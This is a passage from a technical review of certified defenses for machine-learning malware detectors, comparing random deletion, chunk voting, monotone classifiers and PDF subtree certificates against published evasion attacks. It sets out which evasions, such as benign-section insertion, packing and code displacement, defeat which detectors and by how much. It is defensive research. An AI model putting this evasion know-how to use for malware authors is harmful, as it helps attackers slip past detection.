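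MalConvGCT with 4,096-byte chunks has a clean accuracy of 93.26% but a reported certified accuracy of 95.10% against a 1% insertion. A detector cannot certify more files correctly than it classifies correctly, so one of these numbers must be wrong unless they refer to different files. AvastConv with chunk voting was about 87% accurate on the validation files but 95 to 96% accurate on the newer test files, and Gibert and colleagues do not explain why.

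Larger chunks generally lower certified accuracy against large attacks, even when clean accuracy hardly changes. Gibert and colleagues attribute this to small files. With 4,096-byte chunks and no section padding, a 10,000-byte program has three chunks. A patch that crosses a chunk boundary can change two of them and reverse a unanimous vote.

As with DRSM, a malicious program needs at least four chunks to be certifiable against any patch. Without section padding, it needs more than 12 KB of content with 4,096-byte chunks or 1.5 KB with 512-byte chunks, compared with 256 KB for DRSM with 24 chunks. This helps explain why certified accuracy against small patches is much closer to clean accuracy here than in DRSM.

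Large chunks also favour an attacker who divides a payload among many sections. With 4,096-byte chunks, a single new section of 10 KB takes up three chunks, so the attacker gets three votes. Splitting the same data into twenty 512-byte sections gets the attacker 20 votes, because the detector pads each section to a full chunk. With 512-byte chunks, the attacker gets 20 votes either way. Adding up the D values accounts for splitting, but the certified accuracies in the tables are for a single payload.

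These results favour small chunks, but later work has not settled on them. Ponte and colleagues compared 30 detectors, all trained on about 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier. One group of detectors split each program into chunks of a fixed size, such as 32,768 bytes, and another split it into a fixed number of chunks, such as 12. Neither design was consistently better. On test files from the training period, MalConv had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms) of 0.94 with both designs and 0.99 without voting. On programs from 2019 to 2022, its average score was 0.45 with fixed-size chunks, 0.56 with a fixed number and 0.52 without voting. For two of the other three networks, fixed-size chunks did better on the later programs.

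The benchmark did not measure certified accuracy. It tuned the ordinary detectors to a 1% false-alarm rate but not the voting detectors, because Ponte and colleagues feared that changing the voting detectors' output might interfere with certification. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the base classifier's threshold instead.

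## Published malware attacks compared with the certified budgets

Published attacks on malware detectors range from changing a few header bytes to adding more content than the original program contains. Huang and colleagues ran five of them on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and measured the edit distance between each original and its altered version. Two of the five stay within the edit distance that random deletion can certify, while the other three exceed it by a factor of more than 100.

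### Which certificate covers which attack

The table compares the attacks' median distances with the certified budgets of two defenses: random deletion at a rate of 99.5%, which certifies up to 137 edits, and Gibert and colleagues' chunk voting with 512-byte chunks.

| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | Within the random-deletion certificate? | Within the chunk-voting certificate? |
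|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields that do not affect execution | 17 bytes | yes | yes, for most programs |
| Unused bytes of the DOS header | 58 bytes | yes | yes, for most programs |
| Code, which moves to a new section | 17.2 KB | no | only with a very decisive vote |
| Slack space (unused gaps in the file) and data after the last section | 34.7 KB | no | yes, unless the program is small |
| New sections copied from benign programs | 2.10 MB | no | no |

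Windows needs six of the DOS header's 64 bytes. An attacker who overwrites only the other 58 can change at most 58 bytes, so a radius of 58 covers every version of this attack. Random masking also covers both header attacks, because they only overwrite bytes, but it must hide about 99% of the file to reach a radius of 58. In chunk voting, the headers occupy only the first few chunks, so these attacks can change only a few votes.

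Code displacement is harder to certify against because it changes bytes throughout the code section. For example, a 250 KB program might have 500 chunks, 200 of which contain code. If the attack changes every code chunk, adds a 10 KB section and edits one header chunk, the margin can fall by 422 votes. The label is then guaranteed to hold only if at least 461 of the 500 chunks were classified as malicious before the attack.

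Overwriting 34.7 KB in one run would touch at most 69 chunks of the same program, and 319 malicious votes would be enough for a certificate. Each additional gap between overwritten bytes could reduce the margin by up to two more votes. A run of this length is about 14% of the file, and Gibert and colleagues certified 91% of their test files against a 15% patch. In a 70 KB program, the same run would be half of the file, and the certificate would fail.

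No certificate covers an attack that adds 2.10 MB of benign sections to a program of ordinary size. DRSM reads only the first 2 MB of a file, which limits how many votes the added content can affect. But with 24 chunks, its certificate would cover the attack only if the malicious program were larger than about 1.2 MB and all the program's chunks were classified as malicious.

### What random deletion would need to cover larger attacks

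The maximum radius that random deletion can certify is about 0.693 divided by the share of bytes kept. To certify 17,200 edits, the detector could therefore keep only 0.004% of the file, or about 40 bytes of a 1 MB program and 10 bytes of a 250 KB program. Accuracy on Sleipnir2 had already fallen to 83.7% at 99.9% deletion, which keeps about 250 bytes of a 250 KB program. Even a radius of 17,200 edits would cover only half of the attacked files, because 17.2 KB is a median.

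Lowering the share of votes needed to label a program "malicious" helps somewhat. At 5%, the detector can keep about 174 bytes of a 1 MB program, or 44 bytes of a 250 KB one.

No method can give a useful guarantee against 2.10 MB of arbitrary edits. Two files of at most n bytes are never more than n edits apart, because an attacker can overwrite one with the other and then add or delete the difference in length. To certify a 1 MB piece of malware against 2.1 million edits, a detector would therefore have to classify every file of up to 2.1 MB as malicious, including all benign programs.

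Restricting the attacker to insertions removes this obstacle, but random deletion still cannot certify robustness to 2.10 MB of them. To do so with a simple majority, it could keep only a third of a byte, on average, from a 1 MB program. About 72% of the copies would be empty, and the base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, regardless of the original file.

Certificates may be able to cover smaller insertions. Gibert and colleagues inserted 1,024 bytes between the headers and the first section, and undefended MalConv's detection rate fell from 94.2% to 42.0%. With a 5% threshold and 99.5% deletion, the maximum radius for malicious files is 597 bytes. Raising the deletion rate to 99.75% would increase it to 1,196, enough to cover the 1,024 bytes and the accompanying header edits. At that rate, each copy of a 250 KB program would keep about 625 bytes. Huang and colleagues tested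 no rate between 99.5% and 99.9%, so the accuracy of such a detector is unknown.

### What the YARA figure supports

Huang and colleagues defend small radii with their finding that, in 83% of YARA rule matches, fewer than 128 bytes trigger the rule. An attacker may need to edit even fewer bytes to break a match, because a rule that looks for a fixed string usually stops matching when one byte of that string changes.

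However, the 83% refers to matches, and a file may match several rules. An attacker has to break all of these matches to escape detection, and some of the matching bytes may be code that the malware needs.

The figure also applies only to fixed patterns. Attacks on neural networks can be far larger, and the three larger attacks have median distances about 125 to 15,000 times the 137 edits that random deletion certifies.

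The YARA result is a good reason to run a certified detector alongside a rule-based one, because a 20-byte change that escapes a rule cannot change a label with a certified radius of 137. The result provides little evidence about whether that radius will stop an attacker who targets the neural network itself.

### Random deletion outside its certified radius

A certificate covers only attacks within its budget, so researchers have to test larger ones. Huang and colleagues attacked a detector whose deletion rate was 97%, using 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They ran each attack five times per file and counted it as successful if any run made the detector classify the file as benign.

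Huang and colleagues write that the two header attacks tend to fall within their certificates. For the 58-byte attack, this is true of their detectors at 99% and 99.5% deletion, but not of the detector they attacked, which uses 97% deletion and has a maximum radius of 22 bytes.

A white-box attacker can see the network's internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit files and see the resulting scores. The last column shows attacks that Huang and colleagues built against undefended MalConv and then tried on the smoothed detector.

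| Attack | Files | Success on undefended MalConv | Success on random deletion, direct | Success on random deletion, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced code, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Slack space, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| Benign sections, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |
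| | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Header fields, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | VTFeed | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DOS header, black-box | both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random deletion lowers the success rate of the attack that displaces code by 17 to 20 percentage points, but the attack still works on most files. On the VTFeed files, random deletion lowers the success rate of a black-box version from 10.9% to zero.

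Random deletion more than halves the slack-space attack's success rate on VTFeed but raises it by 27 percentage points on Sleipnir2. The VTFeed sample is small, but these differences are too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that such large changes to a file can outweigh the malicious signal, as in an old attack on spam filters that adds words typical of legitimate mail. This could explain why the attack works, but not why the defence helps on VTFeed and hurts on Sleipnir2.

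On Sleipnir2, adding benign sections chosen to fool the smoothed detector directly succeeded on 54.1% of the files, while adding sections chosen to fool undefended MalConv succeeded against the smoothed detector on 99.6%. An attacker would use whichever version works better, so random deletion gave practically no protection against this kind of attack.

Random deletion does not reduce the influence of a large insertion, because it removes the same share of the original and the added bytes. If someone adds 2.1 MB to a 250 KB program, nearly nine tenths of the bytes in each copy left after deletion come from the addition. Deletion can break up a carefully built byte pattern, which may be why transferred slack-space and code attacks nearly always failed, but most of the file still looks like ordinary benign software.

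Black-box header attacks, which the certificates can cover, hardly ever worked even without a defence. Saha and colleagues also tested header attacks with full access to the network: rewriting the DOS header made undefended MalConv miss 49.5% of the files, and changing header fields made it miss 26.5%. A guarantee against 58 edits would seem unnecessary if attackers had only black-box methods, but it rules out an attack that can work with full access.

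### DRSM under nine attacks

Saha and colleagues tested nine attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had classified correctly. The table gives the success rates for undefended MalConv and for DRSM with different numbers of chunks n. All attacks are white-box except the one that uses benign sections.

| Attack | MalConv | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 12 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
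| Longer DOS header | 98.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Whole DOS header rewritten | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Part of DOS header rewritten | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Header fields | 26.5% | 10.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Bytes added at the end | 82.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Slack space | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
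| Displaced code | 89.5% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Instructions replaced in place | 18.0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Benign sections, black-box | 24.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

DRSM with 24 chunks resisted nearly all attacks, including the two that change code throughout the file and fall outside its threat model. Saha and colleagues suggest that these changes are split among several chunks, so they have less influence on each vote.

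The header attacks worked somewhat better with eight chunks than with four. Saha and colleagues suggest that the altered positions may cover more chunks with eight. This seems unlikely, because the headers normally take up only a few kilobytes and would fit within the first chunk, which is 256 KB long.

The number of votes is a more plausible cause of the sharp drop between eight and twelve chunks. A 250 KB program fits into a single chunk when n is 4 or 8, so there is only one vote, and changing the header can reverse it. With twelve chunks, the same program has two votes. Because a tie counts as malware, the attacker has to change both, and edits to the DOS header affect only the first. This fits the results for the rewritten DOS header, where success falls from 41.5% to 5%. It doesn't explain why the success of adding bytes at the end fell from 82.5% to 10% with just four chunks, since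 those bytes would also reach a short program's only chunk.

The 1% attack success rate is far lower than the certificate's worst case. With 24 chunks, the certificate covers only 54% of the test files, even against a small patch.

The attacks were also fairly limited. Saha and colleagues allowed 10 KB for added bytes and for slack space, and let displaced code change at most 1% of the file. They ran most of the white-box attacks for only 10 to 20 rounds, whereas Huang and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds and set no limit on the number of edits. An attacker who added hundreds of kilobytes could influence many more of DRSM's votes.

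False alarms may also account for part of the resistance. A detector that labels more programs malicious is harder to evade, but it also blocks more legitimate software. Clean accuracy was 90.2% with 24 chunks, and Saha and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were benign programs labelled malicious.

### Small chunks against several attacks at once

Gibert and colleagues used 500 malicious files from BODMAS and optimised all their attacks with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the detector's scores. Their strongest test for chunk voting inserted 4,096 bytes after the headers, enlarged the space between sections, added five sections with benign content and appended 10,000 bytes.

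The table shows the share of files that each MalConv detector still flagged. The last column gives the certified share in brackets.

| Attack | Undefended | 20% masking | 3% deletion | 512-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in slack space | 85.0% | 90.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% (95.4%) |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 49.2% | 77.2% | 96.6% (96.6%) |
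| Ten benign sections | 26.2% | 24.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% (93.4%) |
| Enlarged sections | 22.2% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% (90.4%) |
| All of these changes combined | 33.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% (81.6%) |

Chunk voting kept the highest detection rate in every test with MalConv. The combined attack shows that the worst-case detection rate is at most 85.2%. The certified share adds a lower bound of 81.6%, which an attack alone cannot provide. A better search for payloads of the same sizes in the same places could therefore lower detection by at most another 3.6 points. The true lower bound may be slightly lower because Gibert and colleagues' insertion rule leaves out some votes, including those from edited header chunks.

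The genetic algorithm clearly did not find the best attacks. Undefended MalConv detected 33.0% of the files under the combined attack but 22.2% when the attacker only enlarged sections, and an attacker with more options should never do worse. Gibert and colleagues kept only ten candidates at a time and stopped after 50 steps. The detection rates for the methods without a certificate may therefore be much too high.

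The advantage of chunk voting also depends on the network. With MalConvGCT, the undefended detector flagged 81.0% of the files under the combined attack, and chunk voting flagged 83.0%, with a certified share of 69.6%. With AvastConv, chunk voting raised the share of files flagged from 31.2% to 79.2%, and the certified share was 73.0%.

Chunk size explains part of the difference. Gibert and colleagues used 2,048-byte chunks for MalConvGCT in this test. Against ten benign sections, the model flagged 93.0% of the files and had a certified share of 84.4%. With 512-byte chunks, these rates rose to 94.6% and 92.0%.

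All these payloads were much smaller than the 2.10 MB in Huang and colleagues' test. Gibert and colleagues meant to cap the benign sections at twice the size of the original program, but most payloads must have been well below that cap, because the certified share was 93.4% and no program has a certificate against a payload as large as itself.

### A comparison with the wrong deletion rate

Gibert and colleagues conclude that chunk voting outperforms random deletion, but they set the probability of removing a byte to 3%, "as in their original papers". That setting does not appear in Huang and colleagues' paper, which uses deletion rates from 90% to 99.9%, and 97% for the attacks.

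The two numbers add up to 100%, so Gibert and colleagues may have confused the share of bytes that random deletion removes with the share it keeps. Their timings indicate that they ran the detector at 3%, rather than only misstating the number in the text.

| Network | One run on the whole file | 20 times that | Random deletion with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.013 s | 0.26 s | 0.27 s |
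| MalConvGCT | 0.058 s | 1.16 s | 1.33 s |
| AvastConv | 0.054 s | 1.08 s | 1.28 s |

Classifying 20 copies took slightly longer than classifying 20 complete files. The networks would have taken far less time if the copies had kept only 3% of the bytes. Making the copies could not account for the totals, because that step takes the same time for every network and the whole process took only 0.27 seconds with MalConv.

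At a deletion rate of 3%, the certificate does not cover even one substitution. The maximum radius is log(0.5)/log(0.03), or about 0.2, which rounds down to 0. Even if every copy votes for the same class, only 3% of the votes are guaranteed to stay the same after a single substitution.

The deletion rate also affects robustness to attacks that the certificate doesn't cover. At 3% deletion, a run of 20 bytes survives intact in 54% of the copies, so a carefully built pattern can still influence the vote, whereas such a run practically never survives at 97% deletion. The table's results for 3% deletion are therefore weak evidence about the detector that Huang and colleagues proposed.

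The masking detector does use the same setting as the original, the 20% masking that Gibert and colleagues chose in their 2023 study, but that version has no certificate either. The comparison is therefore between one certified method and two randomised methods at settings where neither can certify even one edit.

Correcting the rate might not change the ranking. Huang and colleagues' own tests at 97% show that random deletion fails against large amounts of benign content, and chunk voting has a clear advantage against insertions that are large in bytes but small compared with the file. Settling the matter would require running both methods at their intended settings on the same files, with the same attacks and false-alarm rate.

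### The same attack at very different strengths

Comparing results from separate papers cannot replace such a test. All three teams used GAMMA, a published attack that adds benign sections, but its success against undefended MalConv varied widely. The success rates given here for Gibert and colleagues are approximate conversions from their detection rates.

| Study and files | Success on undefended MalConv | Success on the certified detector |
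|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Sleipnir2 | 99% | 54% direct, 99.6% transferred |
| Huang and colleagues, VTFeed | 76% | 100% |
| Gibert and colleagues, BODMAS | 72% | 0.6% with 512-byte chunks |
| Saha and colleagues, PACE | 24% | 4% with n = 4, 1% with n = 24 |

None of the detectors in the middle column has a defence, so the differences between their results come from the experimental setup. The teams trained MalConv on different files and gave the attack different payloads and numbers of attempts. Saha and colleagues let the attacker see only the final label, while the other two teams revealed the score. A success rate of 1% against DRSM therefore does not show that DRSM would withstand the attack Huang and colleagues used.

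### Packing a program

Some changes replace most of a file at once. The most common is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores the original when the file runs. According to *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025), packing takes malware authors little effort and leaves only this routine and the compressed or encrypted data visible to a detector that doesn't run the file.

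Packing is far outside every certificate discussed so far. Each edit changes the length of a file by at most one byte, so if packing shrinks a program from 250 KB to 150 KB, the two versions are at least 100,000 edits apart. This is about 730 times the radius of random deletion, without counting bytes that differ in the remaining 150 KB. Chunk voting requires most of the original chunks to stay the same, and packing leaves hardly any intact.

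A larger certified radius would not solve the problem. If an attacker and a legitimate company use the same packer with strong encryption, their files contain the same unpacking routine followed by data that looks random. A detector that reads only these bytes has almost no way to tell the files apart, but it would have to do so to guarantee that packing never changes a file's label.

A detector also cannot flag every packed file without blocking many legitimate programs. *PackHero* (2025) cites a study by Rahbarinia and colleagues in which 54% of benign programs and 58% of malware had been packed with known packers.

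Detectors may nevertheless learn to associate packing with malice instead of learning what a program does. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) describes real-world training collections that could teach a model this association, because a much larger share of the malware than of the benign software is packed. The figures from Rahbarinia and colleagues show that this imbalance does not exist everywhere, so a model trained on one collection could fail on another.

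Compressed and encrypted data contains all byte values in roughly equal numbers, and random deletion preserves these proportions even when it removes 99.5% of the file. A detector could therefore still recognise a packed program from the remaining bytes, although hardly any instruction survives. If it relies on this signal, its certificate is valid but protects a label that has little to do with the program's behaviour. An attacker could then change the label by using a packer whose output looks less random, which would again take far more edits than the certificate allows.

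### Recompiling and wrapping

Recompiling malware with different settings can change instructions throughout the code, along with the addresses that refer to them. The closest test is an attack by Saha and colleagues that replaces and reorders instructions without necessarily changing the file's size. It succeeded on 18% of files against undefended MalConv and on 1% against DRSM with 16 or more chunks. A full recompilation can change much more, including the length and order of the code, so this result may not hold for recompiled malware.

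An attacker can also wrap malware in another program that releases the malware when run. Saha and colleagues report that such an attack, by Wang and colleagues (2022), is effective against a variant of MalConv designed to ignore benign content. If the wrapper stores the malware unchanged, the edit consists of all the bytes around it. Chunk voting might still recognise the original chunks if they stay aligned, but it loses its guarantee once the wrapper is as large as the malware. If the wrapper encrypts the malware, the problem is the same as with packing.

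None of the three teams tested packed, recompiled or wrapped versions of their malware. A guarantee against such changes would probably have to be based on a program's behaviour when it runs. Packing changes nearly all of a file's bytes but should preserve most of the system calls the program makes after unpacking, so the distance between the original and packed versions' call sequences could be small. Huang and colleagues, who propose random deletion for such sequences, note that attackers can insert extra calls to disguise a program's behaviour, so the certified radius would still have to be large enough to cover those insertions. *PackHero* notes that packed malware can also use evasive tactics to resist this kind of analysis, and a certificate for a call sequence offers no protection if the malware hides its real behaviour while it is being monitored.

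## Guarantees over program features and permitted transformations

Many malware detectors work from features rather than raw bytes. Features are measured properties of a program, such as the functions it imports, its number of sections or the share of each byte value. A certificate over features does not have to count bytes, so it could cover insertions that exceed every byte budget, depending on how edits to a file change its features.

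### Adding noise to the features

One approach applies randomized smoothing to the extracted features, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise as for images. Some versions also blank out whole groups of features at random. Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise then gives a radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the lower confidence bound on the winner's vote share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to all features. If 90 of 100 copies are classified as "malicious", a Wilson interval (an approximate confidence interval for a proportion) gives p of about 77% at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.3, R is about 0.22.

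This radius does not correspond to any number of bytes. Appending a copy of a program to itself doubles its size but leaves the share of each byte value unchanged, while changing one header byte can make the extractor miss the import table, which may change hundreds of features. If the detector records each import as 0 or 1, adding one import moves the features by a distance of 1. Even 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only about 0.7 at this noise level, so the certificate does not cover a single added import.

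To determine which files are safe, a defender would need a bound on how far each permitted change can move a file's features. The defender can easily measure this distance for one altered file, but only after someone has produced it.

The formula also requires the noise to reach every feature that the attacker can change. If a method adds noise to a random tenth of the feature groups, an altered feature stays exactly as the attacker left it in nine copies out of ten, so the formula does not apply. The noise level must also be the same before and after the attack, so a detector cannot simply search for the best level for each file.

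This gap remains after tests on programs from a metamorphic engine, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions without changing its behaviour. The rewriting may barely change features such as imports and header values. If an ordinary detector also catches the rewritten programs, the test provides little evidence that smoothing helped.

Adding noise to all features can also produce samples that lack the malicious function, as Luo, Lu and colleagues point out in *Certified Robustness of Malware Deep Learning Identification Model Based on Random Smoothing*. The base classifier then votes on feature lists that may not describe working malware.

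### Detectors whose score can only rise

A monotone detector gives a guarantee without noise or voting, because raising any feature value never lowers its malice score. If added content can only raise feature values, no amount of it will let an attacker escape detection.

A simple detector might use three yes-or-no features. A is 1 if the program writes into the memory of other programs, B is 1 if it starts itself with Windows, and C is 1 if it imports a printing function. If printing is more common in legitimate software, an ordinary detector might use the score 3A + 2B − 2C and flag programs that score 4 or more. A monotone detector cannot use a negative weight, so it drops C and keeps 3A + 2B.

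| Program | A, B, C | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1, 1, 0 | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| The same malware with a printing import added | 1, 1, 1 | 3, passes | 5, flagged |
| Legitimate remote-support tool that prints | 1, 1, 1 | 3, passes | 5, flagged |

Adding ten megabytes of benign code cannot turn A or B back to 0, so the monotone detector still flags the malware. However, it also falsely flags the support tool. Any detector limited to these three features must either miss the altered malware or flag the tool, because the two programs have the same feature values.

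A better choice of features can help. Let C instead be 1 if the program *lacks* a signature from a trusted company. With the score 3A + 2B + C and a threshold of 6, the detector flags the unsigned malware, which scores 6, and passes the signed support tool, which scores 5. An attacker who can add any amount of content still cannot easily add the signature.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) reversed signatures in this way in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They counted a signer as trusted only if it had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malware in the training data, and then checked the list by hand. They also merged features that an attacker could swap for one another. Changing packers turns one packer's feature off and another's on, so they used a single feature for "any packer". For the same reason, they combined the functions a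 program lists in its file with those it loads while running. They dropped network addresses and several other categories that attackers can change freely, which left about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

Combining the two kinds of import may also help against packing, because Incer and colleagues had records of each program running in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If the malware behaves normally in the sandbox, its imports still appear in those records, and the packer feature can only increase.

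They tested the detector on programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. When they trained it on older scans and tested it on newer ones, it caught 61.9% of the malware with 1.0% false alarms, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% with 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". But the ordinary detector also had twice as many features, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the extra features from the effect of making the detector secure.

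*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonicity to logs of a program's runtime behavior. Each new log line can raise the model's estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. An attacker therefore cannot evade detection by inserting system calls, whereas under random deletion each insertion counts toward the certified radius.

Chunk voting could gain a similar property by flagging every program with at least, say, ten malicious chunks, regardless of their share of the file. The guarantee would then hold however many chunks were added, as long as the existing chunks stayed intact. But large benign programs would cause more false alarms because they have more chunks that could be misclassified.

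### Inserting and deleting parts of a PDF

A monotone detector gives no guarantee against deletions. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) certifies against both insertions and deletions in PDF files. A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, and a parser can arrange them as a tree. One branch under the root holds the pages, another the metadata, and another the action that runs when someone opens the file. Chen and colleagues measure distance by the number of these top-level branches, or subtrees, that differ. Inserting a thousand pages counts as a distance of one because all the pages belong to the same subtree.

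Each feature is 1 if a particular path exists in the tree and 0 otherwise. Insertions under the page branch can therefore change at most 1,195 features, all known in advance, a bound that a radius in feature space does not provide. An alternative feature set that includes totals such as the page count has no such limit.

Even one subtree allows up to 2^1,195 combinations of features, so the proof covers them all at once. It assigns a range from 0 to 1 to each feature that the attacker may change, and calculates the resulting range of outputs at each layer of the neural network. This range contains every output that could occur and usually some that could not. If the whole range at the final layer means "malicious", the label is certified. Training minimises the network's ordinary error plus the worst error that these ranges allow.

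The table shows false alarms on benign files and the share of 3,416 malicious test files that each detector provably still flags.

| Detector | False alarms | Deletions in one subtree | Deletions in two | Insertions in one | Insertions in all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone, 100 decision trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
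| Network trained for one subtree | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Network also trained for insertions in all 42 | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

The monotone detector has the best guarantee against unlimited insertion and almost none against deletion. The last network is a compromise, with about as many false alarms as the monotone detector. Limiting insertions to one subtree reduces false alarms by more than two thirds, but leaves no guarantee against an attacker who inserts content everywhere.

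These losses in accuracy may be larger outside this small collection. The monotone PDF detectors were about 99% accurate, but the detector that Incer and colleagues tested on more than a million programs missed over a third of the malware.

### Why every robust detector has a monotone form

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines robustness relative to a list of permitted transformations, such as adding a section or an import. A detector is robust if no sequence of these transformations can change its verdict from "malicious" to "benign", no matter how often the attacker uses them or how many bytes they change.

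One direction of the result follows directly. A monotone detector is robust if no permitted transformation lowers any feature.

The structure theorem proves the converse, that any robust detector can be split into a function g and a monotone classifier. The function g turns the original features into new ones that no permitted transformation can lower, and the classifier uses these new features. The proof ranks feature lists by the detector's output and defines g as each list's place in the ranking.

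In the simplest case, g outputs 1 if the original detector says "malicious" and 0 otherwise. Robustness means that no permitted transformation can turn the 1 into a 0, and the monotone classifier only has to pass the value on. (The published proof ranks by score, which needs a small correction, because a score could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without crossing a threshold of 0.5. Ranking by verdict avoids this.)

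The theorem shows that monotone classifiers need not lose accuracy if they have the right features. It is little help in finding those features, because constructing g this way already requires a robust detector.

### Learning the features from attacks

ERDALT, the framework that Gimenez and colleagues derive from the theorem, learns g from examples. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement changes the counts of the two calls by (−1, +1). If the attacker can also make the reverse replacement, neither count is safe to use, but their sum stays the same.

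1. Compare the features of programs before and after known attacks, and record each change as a vector like (−1, +1).
2. Train a linear layer, which forms weighted sums of the features, so that none of its outputs is negative when its input is one of these vectors.
3. Feed the layer's outputs into a monotone network that classifies the program.

Applying several transformations in sequence adds their vectors. Because the layer is linear, its outputs change by a sum of non-negative amounts, so neither the outputs nor the malice score can fall. This proves robustness if the list of vectors is finite and complete and the trained layer meets the condition for all of them.

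In practice the list comes from 1,033 attack examples, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT only empirically robust. The proof also assumes that a transformation changes the features by the same amount in every program. This is not true of byte shares, since adding 10 KB of zeros changes them far more in a small file than in a large one.

Gimenez and colleagues compared detectors on EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, and on 40 features they chose because an attacker without the source code would struggle to lower them. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, and guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the share of 200 malicious files that survived eight black-box attacks of up to 60 seconds each.

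| Features | Detector | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Boosted decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, only features that no example lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

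Only the monotone trees on the hand-picked features have a guarantee, and it lowers AUC by 16 points. On EMBER, making the network monotone without changing its features reduced robustness, because attackers can lower the values of many of those features. ERDALT's linear layer corrects much of this problem.

The random forest, a vote among many decision trees, is not monotone, so it has no guarantee against untested attacks. It looks best overall, but its 100% comes only from short attacks on 200 files.

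### Reducing the cost on Android

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce the drawbacks of monotone detectors by changing how they combine features. Their detector for Android apps, MalSets, represents each permission, function call or web address as text. A neural network turns each text into 200 numbers, and MalSets keeps the highest value in the app for each of the 200 positions. It then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the neural network needs no monotonicity constraint.

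The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated monthly with 400 new labels, and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps.

| Detector | F1 score | Evasion by the white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% |
| Monotone linear model | 23.6% | 0% |

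The constraint still lowers MalSets's F1 score by a fifth, but MalSets does far better than the older monotone designs, partly because it can use features that first appear after training. The older detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 features. For 32% of malicious apps, a benign app could contain all of the malicious app's listed features and would then have to score at least as high, like the support tool in the three-feature example. Herzog and colleagues put the figure at 3% for a detector that uses every feature.

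### When the attacker can do more than add

These guarantees remove the limit on bytes by assuming that the attacker cannot lower the features. Chen and colleagues violated this assumption in an attack on the PDF detectors by moving the malicious code to another place in the file that also triggers it and deleting other content. The attack defeated the monotone detector on every test file with at most ten changed features, and the files still worked as malware. The network trained for both deletions and unlimited insertions still caught 44% after three weeks of attacks.

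For Windows programs, whether the assumption holds depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues note that removing an import requires the source code, which the malware's developer has but someone who buys it ready-made may not. Features recorded in a sandbox are unreliable if the malware hides its behaviour there. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their guarantee.

An attacker can also start from a benign file. When Chen and colleagues inserted malicious objects into a benign PDF, the monotone detector caught 48.8% of the 250 working files this produced, and the network trained only for single-subtree changes caught none. The certificates for malicious files do not cover this attack because it does not start from malware that the detector already flags.

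A defender can run an ordinary detector alongside the monotone one and flag a program if either detector flags it. Incer and colleagues caught 73% of malware this way with about 1% false alarms, close to the ordinary detector's 74%. The monotone detector flagged 56% of the malware, and additions alone could not hide those programs.

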